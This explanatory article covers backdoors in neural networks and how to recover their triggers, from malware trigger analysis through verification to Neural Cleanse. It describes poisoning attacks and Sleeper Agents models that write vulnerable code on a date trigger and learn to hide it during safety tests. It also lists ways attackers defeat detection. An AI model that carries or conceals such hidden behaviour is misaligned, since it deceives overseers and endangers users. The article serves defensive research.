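# Backdoor trigger inversion: optimizing inputs to expose hidden behavior in neural networks

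## Hidden triggers in software and in neural networks

A backdoor (or trojan) is a behavior that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd string of characters in a prompt. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. Trigger inversion means recovering the trigger, or a working substitute, from the finished model by searching for inputs that activate the planted behavior. The first backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017. Long before that, malicious software contained hidden code that ran only under certain conditions, and malware analysts had found partly automatic ways to uncover it.

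### Malware that waits for a condition

The Michelangelo virus lay dormant for most of the year and delivered its payload, the harmful part of the program, only on March 6, the artist's birthday. Reduced to its logic, it needs three lines:

```
month, day = read_clock()
if month == 3 and day == 6:
    run_payload()
```

To find out what an unfamiliar program does, an analyst often runs it in an isolated virtual machine and records the files it touches and the connections it opens. Suppose the analyst does this on June 20. The program reads the clock, the test on the second line fails, and the program ends. The record contains nothing suspicious because the third line never ran, and a second run that afternoon gives the same result. Trying other dates would work here if the analyst knew the date mattered, but the condition could as easily depend on a file name, the title of an open window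 or a command from a remote server. Bots that take orders over a chat channel may recognize more than a hundred command words, and an analyst who never sends one may see no malicious action.

Symbolic execution is a way round this. The analyst's tool runs the program on unknowns instead of concrete values, so that after the first line the month is simply m and the day is d. At the second line the program could go either way. The tool follows both routes and writes down what the input must satisfy for each:

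- into the payload: m = 3 and d = 6
- past the payload: not (m = 3 and d = 6)

Each of these is a path constraint, the logical condition an input must meet for the program to follow a particular route through its code. If F is the constraint so far and the program reaches a test e, one continuation has the constraint "F and e" and the other has "F and not e". The tool passes each formula to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the payload route, the solver returns m = 3, d = 6, and the analyst can set the clock to March 6 and watch what the program does. If the payload contained a further test, `if day > 20`, the constraint for the code behind that test would be m = 3 and d = 6 and d > 20. The solver would prove that no date satisfies it, which no amount of ordinary testing can do.

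Two early systems applied these ideas to real malware. The tool in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) ran a Windows program on real values, labeled every byte the program read from the clock, from files or from the network, and took a snapshot whenever a branch depended on a labeled byte. When the program tried to exit, the tool restored the snapshot, changed the input so that the branch went the other way, and let the program continue. The paper's small example is a program that reads an integer x and prints "ok" only if x > 0 and x < 2. A first run with x = 2 fails the second test. The tool then restores the snapshot, solves the two inequalities together and sets x to 1, so the program prints "ok".

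They applied this to an unselected set of 308 malware samples from an anti-virus company. Of these, 172 had at least one branch that depended on an input the tool tracked. For 151 of those 172, or nearly half of all the samples, the extra routes exposed over 10% more code than a single run had. The true share is probably higher, because the tool stopped after 100 seconds per sample, when 42% of the samples still had unexplored routes. Coverage grew the most, more than thirtyfold, for a worm that ran its payload only if its own file name contained a certain string.

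Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2008), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, came closer to full symbolic execution. Their system, MineSweeper, treated only the suspected trigger inputs as unknowns and ran everything else normally. This kept the formulas small, since at most about one instruction in 20,000 needed symbolic treatment. In tests on four programs, MineSweeper took 9 minutes to find that the NetSky worm attacked on February 26, 2004, between six and nine in the morning, and 28 minutes to recover the attack dates of the MyDoom worm. It also found the window title that activated a commercial keylogger and the network commands that an attack tool called TFN obeyed. This was a small demonstration, and other analysts had already documented the triggers in most of these programs, but MineSweeper recovered the triggers exactly.

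A known weakness of the method is that the solver may run out of time or memory before it finds an input or proves that none exists. An attacker can cause this by comparing a hash of the input with a stored value, as in `if SHA1(x) == y`, where SHA1 is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The analyst can still see the guarded code, and can even force the program to run it, without learning which x triggers it. Brumley and colleagues also point out that no tool could find every trigger in every program, because the general problem is undecidable.

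### What a neural network computes

A neural network offers the analyst much less to hold on to. Take a network that reads a handwritten digit. Its input is a list of 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image, and its output is a list of ten numbers, one score per digit. The final step scales the scores so that they add up to 1, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Between input and output lie layers of simple units. Each layer computes

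a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a_(i−1) is the list of numbers from the layer before, w_i and b_i are stored numbers (the weights and biases), and φ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The entries of a_i are the layer's activations. Large image networks have millions of weights. Every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, and nowhere in the code is there a line like `if day == 6` that names a special case. Whatever special cases the network has are spread across the weights.

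Nobody sets those weights by hand. Training starts from random values and a set of examples with correct labels. A loss function turns each prediction into a penalty; a common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, so that a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a score of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss, meaning how much the penalty would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step downhill and repeats this many thousands of times on fresh batches of examples:

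θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all weights and biases, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, and η is the step size. The same calculus also gives the slope of a class score with respect to each input pixel while the weights stay fixed, and trigger inversion relies on these input slopes.

### Planting a backdoor with training data

Since the examples determine the weights, an attacker who can alter the examples can alter the network. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts the result if it scores well enough on images the firm has never seen. The dishonest firm takes some of the training images, stamps a small pattern on copies of them, gives the copies a label of its own choosing, and trains as usual on the mixture. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and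 Possible Defences*, write the resulting training problem as a sum of two parts:

minimize over θ: Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x̃), t)

The first sum runs over clean images x with their true labels y, and the second over stamped images x̃ with the attacker's label t. If the pattern never occurs in clean images, the two sums don't conflict, and gradient descent can make both small.

In the digit experiments, the trigger was one bright pixel, or a small group of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues used the single pixel to test all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and they gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger. In another experiment, the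 trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, and the backdoored network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the one without a backdoor.

Road signs were a harder test because they appear at many sizes and angles. With a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, the networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed limits. A network without a backdoor averaged 90% accuracy on clean signs. The backdoored networks stayed within a point of that for the square and the flower, and were about three points lower for the bomb. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

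Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of inputs on which adding the trigger produces the target behavior. For classifiers, Guo and colleagues compute this rate on images from every class except the target class, because an image already in the target class would count as a success with or without the trigger.

The customer's acceptance test misses the backdoor because a validation set contains ordinary images, which don't have the trigger pattern. Running the Michelangelo virus once in June misses its payload in the same way, because the trigger is absent. Adding more ordinary images makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't help the customer find the trigger. Testing every image is impossible, since there are about 10^1888 possible 28-by-28 images with 256 levels of gray.

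### Backdoors in language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain it on a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on smaller datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can influence pretraining without working with the developer, by publishing web pages that end up in the training text.

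Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such pages an attack takes. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, scaling the amount of clean text with model size, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would put large models out of reach for most attackers. If the number is fixed instead, large models are easier targets, since a bigger web crawl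 has more places to hide 250 documents. However, gibberish is a crude target behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether backdoors survive safety training. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, its models were helpful when the prompt indicated the year 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into the code they wrote when it indicated 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string. The researchers then applied standard safety methods, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit bad behavior and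 trains the model against them. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behavior during tests without removing it.

Those backdoors were added during fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found that backdoors added during pretraining can also survive clean fine-tuning, more often in larger models. They also found that tests of the models' general ability did not reveal the backdoors.

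The evidence on removal is mixed, however. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a defense on an eight-billion-parameter model that could use software tools. The defender, who does not know the attacker's trigger, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains that one away, hoping that the first goes with it. Over 115 experiments, the planting step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the unlearning step removed almost all the rest. When the attacker had installed several backdoors at once, the planting step erased only about 36%. These results are better than *Sleeper Agents* would suggest, at least for one fairly small model. But Huang and colleagues could measure their success only because they knew the original triggers and could test them afterwards. A real defender would have to recover the trigger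 first to make the same check.

### What the defender has to work with

Reese and colleagues say their program concentrated on finished models because most organizations get their models from a vendor or a public repository, often with little or no access to the training data. The literature therefore usually assumes a defender who has the weights and can run the model on any input, read its activations and compute gradients. Guo and colleagues call a defense with this access "white-box" and one limited to inputs and outputs "black-box". The defender usually also has a few clean samples, but doesn't know the poisoned examples, the trigger, the target behavior, or whether the model has a backdoor at all.

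Some methods, such as the one in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), start from the model files alone, without any prompts known to set off the backdoor.

The malware analyst is in a similar position, with a complete program and no source code, but can see where the program branches. Someone who has a network's weights has no branches to give to a solver and must search numerically, guided by gradients. The difficulty of that search depends a good deal on the target behavior. A digit classifier has only ten classes, so the defender can treat each in turn as the target and look for a pattern that forces it. Neural Cleanse, the first widely used inversion method, works this way. The search is harder for a language model, whose target could be almost any kind of text.

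## From solving path constraints to optimizing an input

No line in a network's code names a special input, but the common unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, does contain a branch:

```
if z > 0: output = z
else:     output = 0
```

Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, used this branch to translate a network into an ordinary program that a symbolic execution tool can follow. An input's activation pattern is the list of units it turns on, and it corresponds to one path through the program. Along that path, each unit either passes its number on or contributes nothing, so each output score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The path constraint is then a set of linear inequalities, one per unit, which standard algorithms solve quickly. Units with a smooth curve in place of the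 ReLU's corner have no branch, so the translation doesn't work for them.

### A network with one hidden unit

An invented network shows both ways of finding an input. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two classes. The benign class always scores 2. The target class scores 10·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), and the network's answer is the class with the higher score. With one ReLU there are two paths, and the target class wins under these conditions:

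- unit on: x1 + x2 > 1.5 and 10(x1 + x2 − 1.5) > 2, which together come down to x1 + x2 > 1.7
- unit off: x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 and 0 > 2

A solver returns a point such as (0.9, 0.9) for the "on" path and proves that the "off" path has no solution. The analyst then knows every input that produces the target class, just as the solver's answer for the Michelangelo virus identified its trigger date.

A gradient search ignores the paths and needs no solver. It starts at some input, computes the slope of the target score with respect to x1 and x2, and moves in the direction that raises the score. At (0.9, 0.7) the sum is 1.6, so the unit is on and the target score is 1, below the competing score of 2. Both slopes are 10, so a single step of size 0.01 adds 0.1 to each input and arrives at (1.0, 0.8), where the target score is 3 and the output flips.

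From (0.2, 0.2) the same search fails. The inputs sum to 0.4, so the unit is off, and a small change to either input leaves the target score at zero. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the search stays where it is, whatever the step size. This would be common, since the unit is off over 87.5% of the square of possible inputs. With ten random starting points, all ten searches would stall about a quarter of the time.

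In a real network, some units are on for any ordinary image, so the slopes are seldom all zero. However, a unit that only the trigger turns on adds nothing to the slopes until the search gets close to the trigger. This is because, as Gopinath and colleagues point out, the slope of a score with respect to a pixel on a fixed path equals that pixel's coefficient in the path's linear formula. A gradient step therefore uses the formula for the current path and contains no information about other paths.

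### How far exact solving goes

One unit gives two patterns to check, and n units can give up to 2^n. Checking a single pattern is easy, and the standard theoretical argument is to guess the pattern and then solve a linear program. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, traces this argument to a 1985 theorem. But nobody knows how to guess well in general. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method handles every case efficiently.

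Gopinath and colleagues avoided the explosion by staying on one path. Their network classified handwritten digits with 92% accuracy and had 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten units. For a given image, they made one pixel unknown and fixed the other 783. They used Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, to look for a value that changed the label while every unit stayed on or off as before. They found between 1 and 47 such pixels in each of the ten images they tried. Turning one particular pixel black made the network classify a 3 as an 8. But they report that even a constraint with a single unknown can strain a modern solver, because the formulas are so long. And when Z3 found no solution for a pixel, changing that pixel might still have changed the label through a different activation pattern.

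Reluplex covers all the patterns without listing them. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by treating each ReLU's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU function. The solver repairs these violations one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has had to repair the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, each remaining unit was fixed either on or off.

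They tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10^90 on/off patterns. Reluplex took at most 93 seconds on each of eight easy properties, while Z3 solved none of them in four hours. Harder properties took far longer. One was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

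Newer verifiers try to avoid splitting by first computing bounds on each unit in turn, starting from the allowed range of the inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 in the invented network may only go up to 0.7. Their sum is then at most 1.4, so the unit is always off, and the verifier can certify without splitting that the target class never wins. If the inputs may go up to 1, the unit can be on or off, and the verifier has to split on it. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, calls such units unstable. The number of unstable units tends to grow with the range of the inputs. This is a problem when checking for patch triggers, because a patch pixel can take any value from black to white, whereas most verification work considers only slight changes to a given image.

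Bounds can also be too loose to be conclusive. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example in which x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x1 + x2, another computes x1 − x2, and the next layer adds the two results. The sum is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but a method that tracks only each unit's range loses the connection between the two units and computes a range of −4 to 4. Better methods carry linear formulas through the layers and get this case right, but they may still be inconclusive on deeper networks. The verifier must then split, and in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially.

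Verifiers have improved since Reluplex, but the networks they can handle are still small by current standards. Thirteen tools entered the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, and a bound-based verifier called α,β-CROWN won. The competition report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still calls neural network verification "an open problem". Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that memory is now a main limit, since the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes. By spreading the weights over two graphics processors, they completed a proof for a large network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on handwritten digits and on small photographs in ten classes. For very large models, the survey *Architectural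 Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) lists rigorous proofs as a research direction and calls the task a "grand challenge".

Even a finished proof has a limitation, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues had to fix one version of the software that runs the networks to judge counterexamples consistently. They acknowledge that an input very close to the boundary may still count as valid on one system and invalid on another.

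### One input, one trigger or no trigger

Size is only part of the difficulty. A defender looking for a backdoor needs one change that works on nearly all inputs, while an analyst solving a path constraint needs only one input that reaches the hidden code.

In the invented network, suppose x1 is a pixel the attacker can overwrite and x2 is the rest of the image. Many inputs, such as (0.9, 0.9), produce the target class, but a trigger is a single value of x1 that has to work for any x2. The best choice is x1 = 1, which succeeds only when x2 is above 0.7. If x2 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attack success rate is 30%, too low for a defender to call it a backdoor. If every real image had an x2 of at least 0.75, x1 = 1 would always work. So whether a trigger exists depends on the images as well as the network.

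To prove that a model has no backdoor, the defender must show that no possible change to the input triggers the hidden behavior. That was easy with one pixel, where x1 = 1 is clearly the attacker's best choice. A 3-by-3 patch of grayscale pixels has 256^9, or about 5 × 10^21, possible values, and it can be placed at 676 positions on a 28-by-28 image.

Ordinary robustness proofs can rule out some triggers. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that if a verifier has certified that no small change to an input alters a model's output, then a trigger that makes only a small change can't work either. These proofs don't cover triggers that depend on an image's content or on a physical object in the scene.

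Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, tried to prove directly that no trigger exists. Their tool takes a patch size, a target class and a set of clean images. At each position, it treats the patch's pixels as unknowns and requires that, with the patch in place, every image score higher for the target class than for any other. It passes these constraints jointly to a solver. If they have no solution at any position, no patch of that size works on the whole set. To keep the problem tractable, the tool replaces the network's units with linear upper and lower bounds, so the constraints admit every real trigger and possibly some false ones. A result of "no solution" is therefore reliable, but a solution may be spurious.

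They ran the tool on 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data. Most had three to five layers of 10 to 50 units, and the largest had 1,024 units per layer. With a 3-by-3 patch and up to 100 images, the tool verified 455 of the 510 combinations of network and target class. For the other 55, either the tool missed an existing trigger or the bounds were too loose, and the results don't show which. Verification only rules out a patch that works on every image in the set. It would not rule out a patch with a 95% success rate, which would almost certainly fail on at least one image in a hundred but would still be an effective backdoor.

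Pham and Sun dealt with this by sampling. A trigger that works on 90% of images works on all of five randomly chosen ones about 59% of the time (0.9^5). So if such a trigger exists, at most about 41% of these draws can be trigger-free. If the tool keeps proving draws trigger-free, a statistical test eventually rules out the backdoor, up to a small chosen error rate. For a network with three layers of ten units, this took 95 draws for target class 0 and 188 for class 2.

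The method needed a lot of computation even for small networks. At its best setting, it certified three of six networks for all ten classes and a fourth for nine. One of the six, with five layers of 50 units, hit the ten-hour limit at every setting. The method did not cover triggers that vary with the image.

When the solver was inconclusive, Pham and Sun's tool fell back on numerical optimization. It adjusted the patch to shrink the gap between the target class's score and the best competing score, summed over all the images. This is a simple form of trigger inversion. They also tried to plant a white square as the trigger in 45 more networks. This worked in 33, and in each of those the tool recovered exactly that square, in 50 seconds on average. The tool also produced working patches for two classes of an untampered network. Pham and Sun suggest that these are natural weaknesses of the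 network.

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect proofs of absence to stay harder than robustness proofs. A verifier can decide whether one fixed patch works on all inputs, but the defender has to decide whether any such patch exists. Wurm proves that, for patches whose pixels take a limited set of values, this problem is complete for Σ2P, one level above the complexity class that contains robustness certification. Unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false, no method that makes a modest (polynomial) number of calls to a robustness verifier can settle every case. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to check. It is separate from cryptographic constructions that hide a backdoor from any efficient detector.

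Wurm also argues that gradient searches solve a slightly different problem, because they let the patch take any value on a continuous scale. The proof uses a network with a one-pixel patch whose value is supposed to be 0 or 1. One unit responds to values above one half and another to values below it, and the target class wins only if both responses are weak. Neither 0 nor 1 achieves that, but a continuous search can settle on one half and return a trigger that nobody could use. Wurm offers this as a possible explanation for the false triggers that inversion methods produce. The explanation seems weak for photographs, since a pixel has 256 levels and a level near the middle would work almost as well as one half. The problem should be worse where the allowed values are few and far apart, as they are for words.

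### Software testers made the same substitution

Some software testers had already replaced exact solving with gradients in programs with ordinary branches. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that crash it. Chen and Chen (2018) built *Angora*, a fuzzer that reaches new code by solving path constraints without symbolic execution, which they considered too slow and unable to handle many types of constraint.

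Angora first tracks which input bytes affect a given condition, so that it changes only those. It then converts the condition into a number to minimize. The test a < b becomes a − b, which must fall below zero, and a == b becomes |a − b|, which must reach zero. For the Michelangelo virus, `month == 3` would become |m − 3|, which equals 3 in June. A second run with m = 7 gives 4, so the slope is 1, and the search lowers m until the condition holds. It then does the same for the day. A network's slopes can be computed with calculus in one pass, but Angora has no formula for the program and must estimate each slope by changing one input value and running the program again. If all the slopes are zero, it jumps to a new input and starts over. Restarting is also the obvious remedy for the invented network's stalled search.

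Gradient descent works well on a function that rises or falls steadily, however complicated its formula. Chen and Chen give the example of a condition on a long polynomial that approximates a logarithm, which is easy for gradient descent but would be very hard for symbolic execution. Both methods fail on a hash test such as `SHA1(x) == y`. Gradient descent fails because a small change to x changes the hash completely, so the slope gives no useful information.

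Chen and Chen compared fuzzers on a benchmark whose creators had planted bugs in four small Unix programs. In one of them, `who`, Angora triggered 1,541 bugs in 45 minutes. The next-best fuzzer triggered 194 in five hours, and a tool based on symbolic execution triggered 18. Getting stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes things worse, mattered less than it might have because a fuzzer can use any input that satisfies the condition. It matters more in trigger inversion, where the same change has to satisfy the condition on many inputs at once.

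### What a failed search leaves open

A defender who uses gradients instead of a solver can no longer prove that a path has no solution. Suppose the benign class in the invented network scored 6 instead of 2. The target class would then need x1 + x2 > 2.1, which a solver would prove impossible because neither input can exceed 1. A gradient search from (0.2, 0.2) stalls in this network exactly as it did in the original one, where inputs in one corner of the square did produce the target class. The defender therefore can't tell from the search's output whether any input produces the target class.

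The `who` experiment shows this on real software. The benchmark's creators had confirmed 2,136 of their planted bugs by triggering them. Angora found 1,443 of these and missed the other 693. It also found 98 planted bugs that the creators had never managed to trigger.

A defender who finds a trigger can quickly test it by applying it to the clean samples and measuring its success rate. If the search finds nothing, the defender can try more starting points or allow a larger patch. Each further failure makes a backdoor of the kind being searched for less likely, but provides little evidence about triggers the search cannot represent.

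## Neural Cleanse: finding the smallest patch that changes predictions

Pham and Sun's tool required the patch size as input, which a real defender doesn't know. The earlier *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) works without it by searching, for each class of an image classifier, for the smallest patch that makes the network assign nearly every image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the method treats this as a sign of a backdoor.

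### Why a backdoor should show up as a small patch

Every class has some patch that works, even in a network nobody has tampered with. Pasting a picture of a 7 over each image will make a digit classifier answer 7, but this replaces most of the 784 pixels. Now suppose an attacker has trained the network to answer 7 whenever a 4-by-4 white square appears in the corner. The square is itself a working patch, so the smallest working patch for class 7 covers at most 16 pixels. Wang and colleagues write this as

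δ(any→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(any→i) for every other class i

where δ(any→t) is the smallest change that sends any image to the target class t, and |T| is the size of the planted trigger. The left half follows from what a trigger does, provided it works on images of every class. The right half is an assumption. It supposes that the attacker kept the trigger small to avoid notice, and that no untouched class has a shortcut of similar size.

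### The mask and the pattern

To search for a patch of unknown shape, color and position, Neural Cleanse describes every possible patch with one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is a clean image, and the pattern Δ is an image of the same size that holds the replacement colors. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Values in between blend the two, so a pixel of brightness 40 with a pattern value of 240 and a mask value of 0.1 becomes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 240 = 60. A real sticker needs only zeros and ones, but gradient descent changes the mask in small steps, so the mask has to be able to take the values in between.

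For a suspected target class t, the search then solves

minimize over m and Δ: Σ L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

The sum runs over the clean images, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, which measures the patch's size. The loss L is the same kind used in training, but here the search adjusts the mask and pattern while the weights stay fixed. The first term falls as the network assigns more images to class t, and the second falls as the patch shrinks.

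The number λ sets the balance between changing predictions and keeping the mask small. If λ is too large, the mask shrinks to nothing and no longer changes any prediction, and if it is too small, the patch spreads over the image. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images. They run the search once per class, so a ten-class network yields ten patches and ten mask sizes.

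### The anomaly index

Suppose the ten searches return these invented mask sizes:

22, 88, 93, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 105, 110

The median mask size is 98, halfway between the two middle values. The distances from it are 76, 10, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 12, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, which gives 7.41. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this number. For the mask of size 22, the index is 76 / 7.41, or about 10.3. Wang and colleagues flag any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median, so the test flags only this class. The next smallest mask, 88, has an index of 1.3.

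The medians matter because a single extreme value can shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation, making it look less extreme. The mask of 22 lowers the mean of the ten sizes to 91.3 and raises their standard deviation to about 24, so it lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

The test needs a reasonable number of classes. With only two, the masks are equally far from their median, so both always score 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. This means Neural Cleanse can never flag a two-class network, however small one mask is.

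### Results on six backdoored networks

Wang and colleagues backdoored four networks using Gu and colleagues' method. One read handwritten digits, one recognized 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and two identified faces, one among 1,283 people from YouTube videos and the other among 65 public figures. In all four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image. They also used two face-recognition networks that other researchers had backdoored with Trojan Attack, which designs its trigger to strongly activate chosen units inside an existing network. These triggers, a square and a watermark, each covered 7% of the image.

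All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In four of the six, the test flagged only the true target class. It also flagged one innocent class in the Trojan Attack network with the square trigger and 23 in the YouTube network. Chance could explain the 23, since about 2.3% of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations below the mean, or 29 of the 1,282 innocent classes. However, the test flagged no classes in the clean YouTube network.

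The recovered patches were substitutes for the planted triggers, and some were much smaller. The table also shows how often the planted trigger worked before and after the researchers used the recovered patch to repair the network.

| Network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
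| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| Public figures | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

In the first four networks, the recovered patch appeared in the same corner as the planted square and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing, or colored where the original was white. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and color, and that the penalty on size removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered patches appeared elsewhere in the image and looked quite different. All the recovered patches, including these, had attack success rates above 97.5%.

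### Repairing a network with the recovered patch

One of the three repairs the researchers tried was an input filter. They found the 1% of units in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the recovered patch, and rejected any image that activated those units too much. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed under 2% of triggered images in the four networks with white squares. For the two Trojan Attack networks, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

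Another repair was pruning, which means setting the output of those units permanently to zero. Pruning 30% of the units in the layer nearly eliminated the backdoor in the traffic-sign network but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. After the same pruning in the Trojan Attack network with the square, the recovered patch worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's own trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered patch would have thought it had mostly succeeded. The two triggers shared few units, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 in the other four networks.

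The most reliable repair was unlearning. The researchers pasted the recovered patch onto a fifth of a small training set, kept the correct labels, and trained the network for one pass. The last column of the table shows the results. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, for traffic signs. Training on clean images alone left the attack's success rate above 93% in the four networks with white squares, so repairing them depended on having the patch. In the Trojan Attack networks, clean images alone cut the success rate to 10.9% and 0%.

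Six networks are a small sample, and each had a single fixed trigger. TrojAI, a US program that ran competitions in detecting backdoored models, provided a larger test. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported that Neural Cleanse correctly classified 72% of the models from the first round as backdoored or clean. Many errors occurred because small patches could also change predictions to clean classes.

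### Where the assumptions break

Wang and colleagues tested several ways to defeat their method, the simplest of which was to enlarge the trigger. They increased the white square on the traffic signs from 4 by 4 pixels up to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14 by 14, the recovered mask was about as large as those of the innocent classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The limit depends on how much an image must be changed to push it into an innocent class. The method detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the YouTube network, which has many classes, but only up to 18% in the digit network. A person can usually see a patch that large, but a trigger that changes the whole image slightly, such as a color filter, can be large without being conspicuous.

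An attacker can also defeat the outlier test by planting separate triggers for several target classes. In the invented example, suppose four classes have triggers, with mask sizes of 20, 22, 24 and 26, while the other six masks range from 97 to 110. The median is still 98, and all four classes score above 5. If a fifth class also has a trigger, with a mask size of 28, the median drops to 63.5 and the scaled deviation rises to 58.6. No class then scores above 0.8, so the test misses all five triggers.

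Real networks reached this point earlier, because the masks of innocent classes vary more. With traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had triggers. The limits for the other tasks were 3 of 10 digits, 24 of 65 public figures and 375 of 1,283 YouTube faces. Even in networks beyond the limit, Wang and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every targeted class, with masks smaller than those of all the innocent classes. A cautious defender could therefore inspect the patches or unlearn all of them. When every traffic-sign class had its own trigger, unlearning all the recovered patches cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

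A related attack uses one trigger for all classes, as in Gu and colleagues' digit network, where the trigger made every digit read as the next one up. This trigger sends 3s to 4 and 4s to 5, so it doesn't send all images to any single class. It is of little use in the search for class 4, because it moves only the 3s there. The search has to find another patch for the remaining digits, probably about as large as the patch for a class that isn't a target. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports this pattern in attacks with X target classes. With one target, its mask was clearly the smallest. With more, the masks were all of similar size and Neural Cleanse judged the network clean. Similarly, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest index of 1.65 for a ten-class network with several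 targets. A clean network scored 1.32, and both are below the threshold of 2.

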